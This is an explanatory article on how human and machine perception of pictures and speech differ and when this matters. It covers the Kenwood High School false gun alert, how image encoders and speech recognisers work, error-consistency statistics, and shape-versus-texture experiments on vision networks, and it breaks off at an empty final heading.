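# Differences between human and machine perception of speech and images, and when they matter to the people nearby

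## How people and machines take in pictures and speech

Machine perception software turns the output of cameras and microphones into something a computer can act on, such as the label "pedestrian" or a line of text. Most of this software now consists of neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights to fit examples, rather than from rules written by a programmer. These networks usually give the answer a person would give on ordinary pictures and clear speech, but on some other inputs they give answers that no person would, which can affect the people who work, drive or go to school near such a system.

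One such case happened at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, on the evening of October 20, 2025. Some teenagers were waiting for a ride home from football practice, and one of them was eating Doritos. Omnilert, a commercial system that was searching the school's camera video for guns, flagged the boy. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and by 7:06 three people had reviewed and cancelled it. The principal, who had missed the cancellation, reported the alert to a school police officer at 7:17, and the first patrol arrived at 7:23. Officers with guns drawn detained four teenagers and found a bag of chips. Kelleher's *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun* reports that the four have since sued the company, the county, its police and the school district.

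The reviewers and the network had the same images and parted ways. It is less clear what the network responded to. The Baltimore Banner quotes the state's Inspector General for Education, who concluded that the perceived threat came from the "hand movement, including its position and angle" and not from the bag, while a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag. People did not all agree either. Omnilert told CBS News, in *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, that the image closely resembled a gun and that it "was verified" before it reached the district, so it seems that someone at the company looked at the frame and sided with the machine. (CBS News also puts the cancellation after the search, which conflicts with the district's timeline.)

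### From light to labels

In the human eye, only the fovea, a small pit at the centre of the retina, gives sharp vision. It covers about two degrees of the scene, roughly the width of a thumb at arm's length. People make up for this by shifting their gaze about three times a second, and where they look next depends on what they want to know and what they have already seen. The brain combines many of these glances into the sharp, steady scene that a person experiences.

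A camera records the whole frame at one resolution, as a grid of pixels, each holding three numbers for red, green and blue. A network called an image encoder turns this grid into a form that later stages can use. In one common design, software shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cuts it into squares of 16 by 16, which gives 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The encoder multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector (a list of numbers), adds a code for the patch's position, and passes all 196 vectors through a stack of layers. In every layer, each vector takes in a weighted mixture of the others, so the vector for a patch of grey skin can carry information about an ear at the other end of the picture. A classifier then converts the result into one probability per label. In a multimodal model (a language model that also takes images, sound or both), the vectors go into the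 language model alongside the words of the question.

An encoder of this kind cannot recover the detail that shrinking removes, unless an engineer has built the surrounding system to crop the original picture and process that part again. A driver who cannot read a distant sign, by contrast, sees more detail by looking at it as the car gets closer.

Information in the brain also travels backwards, through many connections from higher visual areas to lower ones. The vision scientist Thomas Serre pointed to these connections in the World Economic Forum's *Why computers are so bad at comparing things* (2018). The convolutional networks of the time, an older design that slides small filters across the pixel grid, passed information in only one direction. Serre thought this was why the networks learned to judge whether two objects were the same or different when each came in its own image, but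 had trouble when both were in one. The difference between brains and machines is less clear now. A patch encoder still makes a single pass over a still image, but a language model attached to it can use the patch vectors again for every word it produces.

### From sound to words

Hearing starts with the ear separating sound by frequency. The cochlea, a coiled tube in the inner ear, contains a membrane that is stiff near the entrance and slack at the far end, so high tones shake it most near the entrance and low tones near the far end. Hair cells along the membrane turn this movement into nerve impulses, which continuously signal to the brain how much energy the sound has in each frequency band.

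Listeners then add a lot that was not in the sound. If a cough covers the start of a word and leaves only "eel", people tend to report hearing "wheel" when the sentence later mentions an axle and "peel" when it mentions an orange. They also watch the speaker's lips, use their knowledge of who is talking and about what, and can ask the speaker to repeat what was said.

Automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded or live speech into text, begins in a similar way. The microphone delivers a series of pressure readings, typically 16,000 a second. Every 10 milliseconds, the software measures the energy in about 80 frequency bands over a window about 25 milliseconds long. The result is a spectrogram, in effect a picture with time on one axis and frequency on the other, in which one second of speech fills 100 columns. Engineers usually space the bands to match human pitch perception,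 narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, so at this stage the software resembles the ear more closely than a pixel grid resembles the eye.

An encoder network processes the spectrogram much as an image encoder processes a picture. In many systems, a second network, the decoder, then writes out the text piece by piece. The decoder uses context too, choosing each piece based on the text so far and the word patterns in its training data. But it usually has no information about the room, the speaker's face or the task at hand, and most transcription software can't ask the speaker to repeat something.

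### What training rewards

Neither the patches nor the spectrogram determines what a network will treat as a cat or as the word "cat". Training does that. For a picture $x$ with correct label $y$, training on labels adjusts the weights so as to lower the loss

$$-\log p(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. Only that one probability enters the formula. If a network gives a photograph of a dog 0.7 for "dog", its loss is about 0.36 whether the other 0.3 went to "cat" or to "car", though a person would find the second confusion far stranger than the first.

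The formula also doesn't measure how a network reaches its answers. Suppose every elephant in the training pictures has both an elephant's outline and grey, wrinkled skin. A network that relies on outline and one that relies on skin will both score perfectly. In *AI doesn't 'see' the way that you do*, published in The Conversation in March 2026, Robbins, Daggett and Hout use this to explain why, by their account, many vision systems label a hairless Sphynx cat "elephant". A system that relied on shape might still answer "tiger", which is also wrong but is an error a person can understand. Robbins and colleagues also describe a medical case, in which a network learns to link disease with the source of a scan or with a recurring blemish in the image. Such a network can do well in training without learning the signs of the disease.

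Many newer image encoders learn from pictures paired with captions instead of from a fixed list of labels. Given a batch of, say, 1,000 pictures and their captions, training moves the vector for each picture closer to the vector for its own caption and further from the other 999. This rewards the encoder for capturing much more than a single label would, since a caption may mention the sofa, the lamp and the weather, but only for details that help distinguish one caption in the batch from the rest. If no caption records which way the cat is facing, the encoder need not represent it. Similarly, when speech recognisers learn from recordings paired with transcripts, the transcript specifies the words but not which features of the sound the network uses to identify them.

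An invariance is a change in the input that leaves a perceiver's response the same. An apple sends very different light to the eye by lamplight than in daylight, but people call it an apple in both. A child and a man produce very different sound waves when they say "apple", but listeners hear the same word. A machine may lack an invariance that people have, so that taking the fur off a cat in a picture changes its answer. It may also have invariances that people lack, and give the same answer after a change that anyone would notice. Training gives a network the invariances it needs for its training examples but does little to determine its other invariances.

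Robbins and colleagues argue that the cause is this narrow training, not anything inherent in machines. People learn what an elephant is along with its size, its habitat and the other animals. They also regroup things as their purpose changes, putting a mug beside the glasses in a cupboard but into any gap that fits it in a moving box. An earlier experiment from 2019, described in Princeton University's *To See Like a Human*, gives this explanation some support. Researchers trained classifiers on people's confidence in different labels, such as an even split between "airplane" and "bird", instead of a single correct label. Those classifiers placed dogs nearer to cats than to cars, as people do, and coped better with tiny changes to the images.

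### The argument for sharp divergence

The concern in its general form has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Agreement between a person and a machine on ordinary inputs does not fix how the machine behaves on other inputs.
2. People near the machine assume that it has perceived what they perceived.
3. So when the machine meets one of those other inputs and gets it wrong, the error surprises the people nearby, who have taken no precaution against it.

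Premise 1 follows from the way training works and is hard to deny, but it gives no quantities. If the inputs that people and machines perceive differently almost never occur on a particular road or hospital ward, the conclusion may be true there but not matter much. Robbins and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a defaced stop sign, which a driver recognises from its shape and setting but a network might classify as a billboard. They name no system that failed in this way.

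The best evidence for Premise 2, which is a claim about people, comes from robotics. Thellman and Ziemke, in *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, argue that people are poor at working out what a robot knows about their shared surroundings, because most people do not understand how its sensors work. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, give a measurable example. People have a field of view of over 180 degrees, while the camera on Pepper, a humanoid robot, covers 54.4 degrees. In an earlier experiment by the same group, a robot was tidying the middle of a table when a person asked it to pass a cup at the far end, outside the camera's view. Participants assumed the robot could see the cup and wanted an explanation when it did not hand it over.

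In the newer experiment, 41 people worked with the robot Pepper to assemble a model aeroplane and guessed which objects it could see. Some of the time, a headset showed them the limits of its view, for instance as virtual blocks on the table. People guessed more accurately with each of the four kinds of marker that Wang and colleagues tried than with no marker. Confidence was generally high and did not differ significantly between the designs, which suggests that people who are wrong about what the robot can see feel about as sure as people who are right.

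Ordinary language probably encourages people to credit machines with human-like perception. Brookings' *The danger of anthropomorphic language in robotic AI systems* contrasts "The robot sees an apple" with "The robot detects an object that has the appearance of an apple". The first suggests that the robot knows everything a person knows about apples, including that they crunch and grow on trees. The survey *Robotic Vision for Human-Robot Interaction and Collaboration* (Robinson et al., 2023) warns that people who credit a robot with human-like perception may give it more responsibility than it can handle.

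This evidence supports premise 2 for robots that have a head and eyes, and mostly about where they can see. It is less certain that people make the same assumption about a camera on a wall, or about how software sorts what is in plain view. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) treats the mismatch between a robot's real abilities and those people expect as a known problem. It suggests that less human-sounding explanations might reduce the mismatch, which would make the assumption partly a product of design. At Kenwood, the staff had good reason to expect false alarms. The district had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% of them required a call to the police, according to The Baltimore Banner's account of the Inspector General's report. But the teenagers were taken by surprise. Their lawsuit says they found armed police around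 them "for no apparent reason".

### Two replies

Some researchers answer that the gap is closing, or that poor measurement made it look wider than it is. The networks that Serre described in 2018 are no longer the leading design, and the Princeton result suggests that changing the training data can remove some of the strangeness. A comparison can also be unfair to the machine, for example if people can look for longer, or if the experimenter marks a sensible answer wrong because it was not on the list. This reply does not refute premise 1, but if it is right, the inputs that people and machines perceive differently are fewer than the well-known examples suggest, and perhaps fewer each year.

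The other reply is that a machine need not perceive as people do to be safe. A smoke alarm does not detect fire the way a person does, and it goes off at burnt toast, but everyone in the house knows this and the mistake takes only a minute to deal with. On this view, the things to examine are how much harm an error can do and how it would be caught. The Kenwood case can support either side. The error was caught within two minutes, and the harm followed because the principal overlooked a message. But the harm would not have happened without the false alert.

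Robbins and colleagues accept part of this reply, since they write that AI need not process information exactly as people do. They also distinguish two meanings of "alignment". Representational alignment is the degree to which a model treats things as similar or different in the way people do. Value alignment means ensuring that a system pursues the outcomes people intend. A gun detector can have the purpose its owners want and still represent a hand held at a certain angle as too similar to a gun, and a system that sorted faces just as people do could serve a purpose that most of them would reject. Robbins and colleagues hope that progress on representational alignment, which researchers can measure by asking people which two of three pictures are more alike, will be a step towards solving the broader problem of value alignment. Their article offers no evidence that it will be, but the case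 for human-like perception in a camera or a transcriber does not depend on it.

### Three senses of "different"

Much of the disagreement between the two camps comes from the word "different", which can refer to accuracy, errors or invariances. A difference in accuracy is the simplest kind. For example, a person might name 95 out of 100 pictures correctly and a machine 85, or the other way round.

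A person and a machine can be equally accurate but make different errors. If each names 90 of 100 pictures correctly, they may have missed the same ten, probably because those pictures were blurred or ambiguous, or they may have missed ten each with none in common. The difference matters to someone supervising the machine, because in the second case the machine fails on pictures that looked easy to the supervisor. However, when their errors don't overlap, the person and the machine can catch each other's mistakes, which they can't do if they miss the same ten.

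A person and a machine could give the same answers to all 100 pictures, mistakes included, and still have different invariances. Their answers could then differ as soon as someone dims the light, removes the fur or alters the pixels by an amount too small to notice. To find such a difference, an experimenter has to change the input deliberately and record whose answer changes.

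## Setting up a fair comparison between people and a model

These experiments give the same pictures or recordings to people and to a model and compare the answers. The two rarely work under the same conditions. A volunteer sees each picture briefly, gets tired, and has a lifetime of looking at things to draw on, whereas a network receives every pixel, doesn't tire, and has only its training examples. When the answers differ, the cause may be a difference in perception or just a difference in how the two were tested.

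Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, approaches this problem with a distinction from cognitive science. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) defines competence as the internal knowledge behind an ability. Performance is the behaviour that an observer can record. A student who knows the answer but runs out of time has the competence but performs badly. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, give an example from vision. Some alterations to a picture are too small to change any pixel as a monitor displays it, so a person who fails to react to them may have no way of seeing them. This failure is little evidence of how the person sorts objects.

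The distinction between competence and performance is more useful to a scientist than to someone who works beside the system. If a camera misses a cyclist because the picture was too small, the result is the same as if the network had misclassified the cyclist. Competence matters for predicting the effect of a change, since a sharper lens would fix the first failure but not the second.

### Matching the conditions

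Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) give a checklist for researchers in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*. They recommend aligning the conditions for people and machines, isolating the property being studied, and distinguishing a mechanism that is sufficient for a task from one that is necessary. They also recommend testing whether a result holds outside its original setting, and not assuming that a machine behaves as it does for human reasons.

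Aligning the conditions can reverse a finding. An earlier team cropped photographs and lowered their resolution step by step until most people could no longer name the object. Between the smallest crop people could recognise and the next one down, the share who were right fell by 0.71 on average. Machine vision algorithms fell by only 0.14 on the same crops, and the team concluded that human vision uses features that the machines lacked. But the team had chosen those crops based on people's performance. When Funke and colleagues repeated the search using a network's own scores to choose the crops, the network's drop was 0.99, so it also depended on precise details, though not the same ones as people. "The same stimuli" can mean the same images or images chosen by the same procedure, and here the two led to opposite conclusions.

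Similar scores can mislead as well. In another of their experiments, people had to find the closed outline among stray lines and were right 88% of the time. A network trained on such pictures reached 99.95%, so it seemed to have learned what a closed outline is. Yet its accuracy fell almost to chance when the researchers changed the colour or thickness of the lines, while people did just as well with white lines as with black ones. A different network, which could only use patches of 33 by 33 pixels, still reached nearly 90%, apparently by looking for the loose end of a short line. The task did not require anyone to take in the whole outline. (The original network did not seem to depend on loose ends either, so what it did use remained unclear.)

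People's score of 88% also matters, because a researcher who assumed that people always get such a task right would hold the model to too high a standard. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against scoring machines by an inflated idea of human competence.

Experience is harder to equalise. Serre's view that one-directional networks have trouble with same-or-different judgments is based on 2018 experiments with networks of up to six layers. Funke and colleagues tested a deeper one-directional network that had already been trained on ordinary photographs. After 28,000 examples per problem, it reached high accuracy on all 23 problems of a standard reasoning test, including the same-or-different ones. With 1,000 examples per problem, it did worse on the same-or-different problems than on the spatial ones. They do not count this as a difference from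 people, because adults come to the test with years of practice and nobody knows how an adult without that practice would do.

A network that makes a single pass over a still image has no direct equivalent of viewing time. Researchers often show people a picture for a fifth of a second or less, which is closer to a single pass because it leaves no time for a second glance. But if a study is testing what a human supervisor could catch, participants should get as much time as the supervisor would have.

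A fair comparison also needs enough human participants, with known skills. With only three or four, researchers can mistake one person's habits for a fact about human vision. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) point out in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* that some studies don't report how many people took part or how expert they were.

### How the answer options changed a verdict

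Zhou and Firestone studied "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but get a confident label from a network, and other pictures built to make networks err. They showed 48 fooling images to 200 people online. Each image appeared above the network's label for it and a label drawn at random from the other 47 images, and people had to guess which one the network had given that image. They were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They also beat chance when the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" against "bagel" for a golden blob, and when all 48 labels were on the screen. In all eight experiments, on five sets of pictures, more than 80% of participants did better than chance. Zhou and Firestone concluded that human intuition may be a surprisingly reliable guide to how a machine will err.

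Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to how participants were counted as agreeing with the network. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone guessing at random matches the network about once. Participants with two or more matches therefore counted as above chance, as did half of those with exactly one. By this rule, 45% of participants guessing at random would appear to agree with the network. Average agreement, which the researchers calculated from the same data, gives a different impression.

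| Task with the 48 fooling images | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Guess the network's label out of 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| "What is this?", with the same 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |

None of the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments agreed with the network on at least half of the pictures. The instructions made almost no difference, since average agreement was about 10% whether people were asked to guess the machine's answer or give their own.

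Dujmović and colleagues then changed the alternative labels that people could choose from. One picture contains a bright orange curve, and the network labelled it "volcano" with over 99% confidence. The researchers offered people "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as alternatives, all of which suit an orange curve. Across ten pictures, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time when the alternatives were look-alikes and 49.8% of the time when they were random, where chance was 25%. On new pictures generated to resemble television static, agreement was at chance.

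Zhou and Firestone had already conceded that people probably could not name the pictures without some idea of the options. They also noted that the network had no way to answer that something looks like a bagel but isn't one, as a person might say that a cloud looks like a dog. Dujmović and colleagues picked the look-alike labels by eye to make the choice hard, so 28.5% is no more natural a figure than 74%. People seem to notice some of the coarse features that the network responds to, such as colour and curvature, but these leave a person with a group of plausible labels, while the network outputs one. How well a bystander could anticipate a machine's mistake would then depend on the job. On a defaced speed-limit sign, Zhou and Firestone's own example, only a few wrong numbers are possible, but mistakes are much harder to anticipate when a camera can report any of a thousand objects.

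### Counting shared errors

Raw agreement also depends on accuracy. Two observers who are nearly always right will nearly always agree, even if their rare mistakes have nothing in common. Error consistency corrects for this by measuring how much two observers err on the same items beyond what their accuracies alone would produce.

If observer A is right on a share $p_A$ of the items and observer B on a share $p_B$, and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share

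$$p_{\text{exp}} = p_A\,p_B + (1-p_A)(1-p_B).$$

Error consistency compares this with the share $p_{\text{obs}}$ on which they actually were both right or both wrong, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Suppose a person and a model are each 90% correct. Chance agreement is then $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. If they agree on 85% of items, kappa is $0.03/0.18$, or about 0.17. If they agree on 94%, it is $0.12/0.18$, or about 0.67. On 1,000 pictures, each makes 100 mistakes, and they would share 10 of them by chance. At a kappa of 0.17 they share 25, at 0.67 they share 70, and at 1 they share all 100. If they share none, kappa is about −0.11, which is negative because they share fewer mistakes than expected by chance.

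The comparison needs many pictures. With only 100, the kappa of 0.17 has a standard error of about 0.2, so the true value could easily be zero. With 2,000, the standard error falls to about 0.04. Kappa also means little when people and the model are both almost perfect, because there are few mistakes to compare, so researchers usually make the pictures harder.

Kappa also doesn't show which wrong answer each side gave. If a person calls a blurred dog a cat and the model calls it a car, this still counts as a shared error. A companion measure, misclassification agreement, uses only the items that both got wrong and measures how often they chose the same wrong label, with the same correction for chance.

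### How well people predict each other

The noise ceiling is the best score a model could reach at predicting people, given how much people differ among themselves. A kappa of 0.4 between a model and people would therefore be poor if people reached 0.8 with one another, but excellent if they reached only 0.4.

People can disagree a lot with one another, even about faces. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated faces that a classifier placed on the border between two emotions. They showed each face for 200 milliseconds and asked people to choose one of six emotions. Across 66 people and 1,678 faces, the answers varied for the vast majority of the faces. If half of the people call a face angry and half call it afraid, no single answer can match more than half of them.

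Researchers often estimate the ceiling on a model's score from how often people agree with each other, which can set it too low. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each person independently gives the more popular one 70% of the time. Two people then agree $0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$ of the time, but a model that always gives the popular answer agrees with each person 70% of the time. A model can therefore exceed the human figure just by answering more consistently than individual people do.

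### Judging what is alike

People and models may make hardly any errors on clear pictures, but researchers can still compare how they judge similarity. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three items and picks the one that fits least, which makes the other two the most similar pair. Shown a strawberry, a lemon and a fire engine, one person might remove the fire engine because it isn't food, and another might remove the lemon because it isn't red. From thousands of these choices, a researcher can work out which properties count most for people and whether they count as much for a model. A model that guessed at random would match a person's choice a third of the time. Engineers can also train a model on these choices. The task avoids rating scales, which people use in different ways, but it needs a lot of data. A set of 360 pictures contains about 7.7 million possible groups of three,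 compared with 64,620 pairs.

In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used 360 photographs of rocks of 30 types. They had several multimodal models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, rate the similarity of every pair from 1 (most dissimilar) to 9 (most similar). They then used multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into an eight-dimensional map, on which rocks with high mutual ratings lie close together. An earlier study had produced a map of the same rocks from people's ratings.

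Sanders and colleagues rotated and stretched GPT-4o's map to fit the human one. Positions on the two maps then correlated at 0.93 for lightness, 0.91 for shininess and 0.86 for grain size. The correlation was weaker for red–green hue, at 0.32, but rose to 0.80 when they gave the model's map two more dimensions. The average over all eight was 0.75, compared with 0.54 for an older network trained only to label pictures.

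They then tested which map better predicted what other people had done when they learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten types. They used a standard model of human categorisation, in which the probability that someone puts rock $i$ into type $J$ grows with the rock's closeness to known examples of that type:

$$P(J \mid i) \propto \Big(\sum_{j \in J} e^{-c\,d_{ij}}\Big)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two rocks on the map, and $c$, $\gamma$ and a small rate of random guessing are fitted to the data. The formula explained 89.5% of the variance in people's choices with GPT-4o's map, 86.0% with the map from Meta's Llama 4 Scout, and 83.5% with the map from people's own ratings. It explained about 75% with the maps from two other multimodal models and 55% with the map from the older labelling network.

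Sanders and colleagues suggest that the best models supply a less noisy version of human judgment. That is plausible, because most pairs had only one or two human ratings, while each of GPT-4o's ratings was a weighted average over its 20 most likely responses. When the researchers added five more properties of the rocks to the formula, the model's lead over the human map shrank to 0.7 percentage points (92.8% against 92.1%). The result is good evidence that some models from 2024 and 2025 arrange clear photographs of one kind of object much as people do, but not that their ratings capture human perception better than people's own ratings do.

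### The same question with degraded pictures

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, found a wider gap when they looked at errors. They compared 31 models with people on photographs from 16 categories under 14 kinds of test condition, including blur, noise and low contrast. Since there is no obvious way to say how much blur equals how much noise, they graded each distortion by its effect on people:

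$$\Delta = \frac{\bar{l}_{d} - \bar{l}_{ud}}{s_{ud}}.$$

The two values of $\bar{l}$ are people's average accuracy on distorted and undistorted pictures, on a logarithmic scale called the logit, and $s_{ud}$ is the spread of the undistorted scores. People averaged a logit of 2.14 on undistorted pictures, or about 89% correct, with a spread of 0.28. A distortion that lowers their accuracy to 50%, a logit of 0, therefore scores about −7.6, whether it is blur or noise.

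Xu and colleagues left out distortions so severe that people could only guess. For the rest, they averaged error consistency and misclassification agreement between each model and people, then divided that by the same average between people. No model agreed with people nearly as much as people agreed with each other. Which models came closest depended on the difficulty. On mildly degraded pictures, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than patch encoders. On badly degraded pictures the order reversed, and under heavy blur or noise the convolutional networks' error consistency with people was close to zero. Models trained on captioned pictures did comparatively well at both levels.

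The gap between models and people appeared under many distortions, but its exact size is uncertain because only four people saw each condition. That gives six pairs for estimating how much people agree. The caption-trained models were versions of CLIP and BLIP, and none of the 31 models was a current multimodal chat model, so the newest systems may have narrowed the gap.

The rock study and the degraded-picture study don't contradict each other. They used different models, pictures and tasks, and even a single model could do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a model might arrange clear pictures of dogs, cats and cars just as people do, but represent a slightly blurred dog with a vector closer to those for cars, while people still see it as most similar to the other dogs. Comparing the model's ratings of clear pictures with people's would not reveal that shift, however closely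 the ratings matched.

The two measures of error can also give different results. When Xu and colleagues lowered the contrast, models and people often failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers. More accurate models also don't always make more humanlike errors. Patch encoders usually beat convolutional networks on undistorted pictures, but on mildly degraded ones their errors were the least like people's of any model type in the study.

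## Testing whether a vision model recognises things by shape

Error consistency shows whether a model fails on the same pictures as people, but not which features of a picture it relies on. Ordinary photographs don't show this either, because an object's shape and its texture (the pattern of its surface) both indicate the same answer. Researchers therefore edit pictures to make shape and texture conflict, remove one of them, or rearrange the pieces of an outline. They then compare the model's answers with people's.

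### Shape against texture

One well-known test picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. People call it a cat. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of this kind in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), and the usual score for such a test is the shape bias:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{\text{shape}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}.$$

$N_{\text{shape}}$ is the number of pictures for which the model's label matches the object that supplied the outline, and $N_{\text{texture}}$ is the number for which it matches the object that supplied the surface. Suppose that, out of 100 pictures, the label matches the shape on 30, the texture on 45, and neither on 25. The model's shape bias is 30/75, or 40%, and its texture bias is the remaining 60%.

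The formula leaves out the 25 other answers. A model that named the shape on four pictures, the texture on one, and something unrelated on the other 95 would have a shape bias of 80%, even though it recognised almost nothing.

Before 2018, networks seemed to use shape much as people do. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) found that networks trained only to label photographs became sensitive to small variations in shape. These networks also accounted for people's shape judgments on several sets of pictures where earlier models had mostly failed.

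Geirhos and colleagues proposed the opposite, that texture matters more than overall shape to convolutional networks. They argued this partly because networks restricted to small patches of an image still did well on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs that many networks train on. Such a network can't use a whole outline, so local texture must be enough to tell most of the objects apart. In the conflict test, four networks gave answers such as "elephant", "can" and "clock" that matched the surface texture, according to Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*. The neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte told the magazine that texture is easier for a network to pick up because far more pixels carry it than form an object's outline. A square object 100 pixels wide has 10,000 pixels of surface but only about 400 along its edge.

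### A version with shading

The cat with elephant skin isn't a pure test, because the editing leaves traces of the cat's eyes and face. Pasting a texture into a flat silhouette removes those traces, but it also removes the shading that shows an object's depth. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) avoided both problems by using 100 computer models of objects in ten categories, including elephants, mugs and telephones. They rendered each object in white from 12 angles and covered it with each of 100 textures. This produced 120,000 pictures with shading, and they made a flat version of each.

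The experiment used five networks: three copies of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, each trained differently, and two patch encoders, ViT and Swin. On the flat pictures, the networks named the shape 35% of the time on average and the texture 27%, a shape bias of 56%. With shading, they named the shape 46% of the time and the texture 19%, and the shape bias rose to 70%.

The 125 students who took the same test named the shape correctly on 87% of the flat pictures and 92% of the shaded ones. They had an advantage because the instructions told them to name the shape, whereas a network can't be told whether to report shape or texture. But this doesn't explain the gap, since the networks would still have scored only a little over 60% on the flat pictures if every texture answer had counted as correct. Networks with a shape bias of 70% therefore recognised shapes about half as often as the students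 did.

All the networks except Swin favoured shape even on the flat pictures. The ResNet-50 with ordinary ImageNet training did so too, although Geirhos and colleagues had described that kind of network as biased towards texture. Some of the apparent rise in shape bias since 2018 may therefore come from the test pictures and categories rather than from better models.

Special training made little difference here. Geirhos and colleagues had raised a network's shape bias by adding photographs repainted in artists' styles to its training, so that texture no longer indicated what the object was. A ResNet-50 trained this way had a texture bias of 42% on the flat pictures of Cutler and colleagues, compared with 44% after ordinary training and 41% after training on blurred photographs.

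ViT had the lowest texture bias of the five models and Swin the highest. Unlike ViT, Swin relates only nearby patches in each layer. But ViT was also trained on around 300 times as many pictures, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the design from that of the data.

### Whether the network lacks shape information or ignores it

A network that names the wrong object may lack usable information about shape, or it may have this information and give it too little weight. Cutler and colleagues tested this by retraining ViT to name the shape in their shaded pictures. In one version, they retrained only the final layer, so the network could use its existing features differently but couldn't learn new ones. Its accuracy rose from 62% to over 95% on the shaded pictures, and it reached more than 80% on the flat ones.

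So ViT already had much of the information, but ordinary training had given it little weight. In the previous section's terms, ViT partly had the competence but didn't show it in its performance. However, all the training and test pictures came from the same 100 objects, so ViT may have learned those particular outlines and might do worse on a mug it had never seen.

People and networks also seemed to use shading for different purposes. On familiar views, where an object faced the viewer or appeared in profile, people were right 95% of the time with or without shading. On unfamiliar views, where it faced away, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. The networks gained more from shading on familiar views (12 percentage points) than on unfamiliar ones (8 points). Cutler and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks treat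 it as one more surface pattern. The argument is plausible, but it is not conclusive because people's scores on familiar views were already so high that shading could hardly have improved them.

### Showing only one cue

A plain silhouette tests whether a model can use an object's outline when no other cue conflicts with it. The networks that Kubilius and colleagues tested in 2016 named about 40% of silhouettes correctly, according to *Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (2023). Success depends on the kind of object. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018), Baker, Lu and colleagues filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of another object and showed them to VGG-19, a convolutional network. Its first answer matched the shape for only five of them, and the correct label for the shape ranked 209th on average among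 its possible answers. The network relied more on shape than on texture for man-made objects, and more on texture for animals.

A much larger study appeared in the journal *iScience* in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs. According to the news agency dpa-AFX in *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, they altered 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some became black silhouettes, and others became patches of texture, such as fur, with no outline. A further set filled the frame with many small copies of objects, which kept the inner details but destroyed the usual outline.

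No network reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions, according to He in ABC Color's *La inteligencia artificial no es tan buena como los humanos para reconocer objetos* (2026). The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. Models trained on both pictures and text were much more like people overall, but they lost this advantage when the object's overall shape was disrupted or was the only cue. The news reports give no accuracy figures, so they don't show how large the gap is.

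In a follow-up experiment, the researchers filled the outlines of animals and objects with many small crosses. People still named them easily, but most of the models failed, labelling cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window screens or chain mail. The German broadcaster Deutschlandfunk (2026) also reported these errors.

This is another conflict test, with crosses filling the cat's outline instead of elephant skin. "Crossword puzzle" reasonably describes the filling, but the mistake would still matter to someone relying on the system to find the cat. He and colleagues suggest that the weakness could affect self-driving cars and visual prostheses in fog or at dusk, when people fall back on coarse outlines. They infer this from edited pictures, since the reports describe no test in fog.

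### Rearranging the outline

A model that recognises a silhouette may not be using the whole shape. For example, it could label a picture "elephant" from the curved edge of the trunk alone, wherever that edge appears. Researchers call the arrangement of the parts the configuration, or global shape, and the edges of each part local contours.

Baker, Lu and colleagues tested the roles of global shape and local edges separately by altering silhouettes that networks had labelled correctly. When they scrambled the parts, people's accuracy fell to 28%, but the networks mostly gave the same labels. When they kept the overall shape and changed the fine detail of its edge, people had no trouble recognising the objects, but the networks no longer could. The researchers concluded that the networks had access to local edges but not to global shape.

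In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and Elder (2022) repeated the idea with animal silhouettes they called "Frankensteins", which Elder described to York University as objects "taken apart and put back together the wrong way around". The rearrangement made recognition harder for people but not for the networks.

In the conflict test, a model shown a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin can answer "cat" just by finding two pointed ears, and the test counts that as a decision by shape. A rise in shape bias therefore shows that a model depends less on surfaces, but not that it takes in the whole outline.

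### Joining up a broken outline

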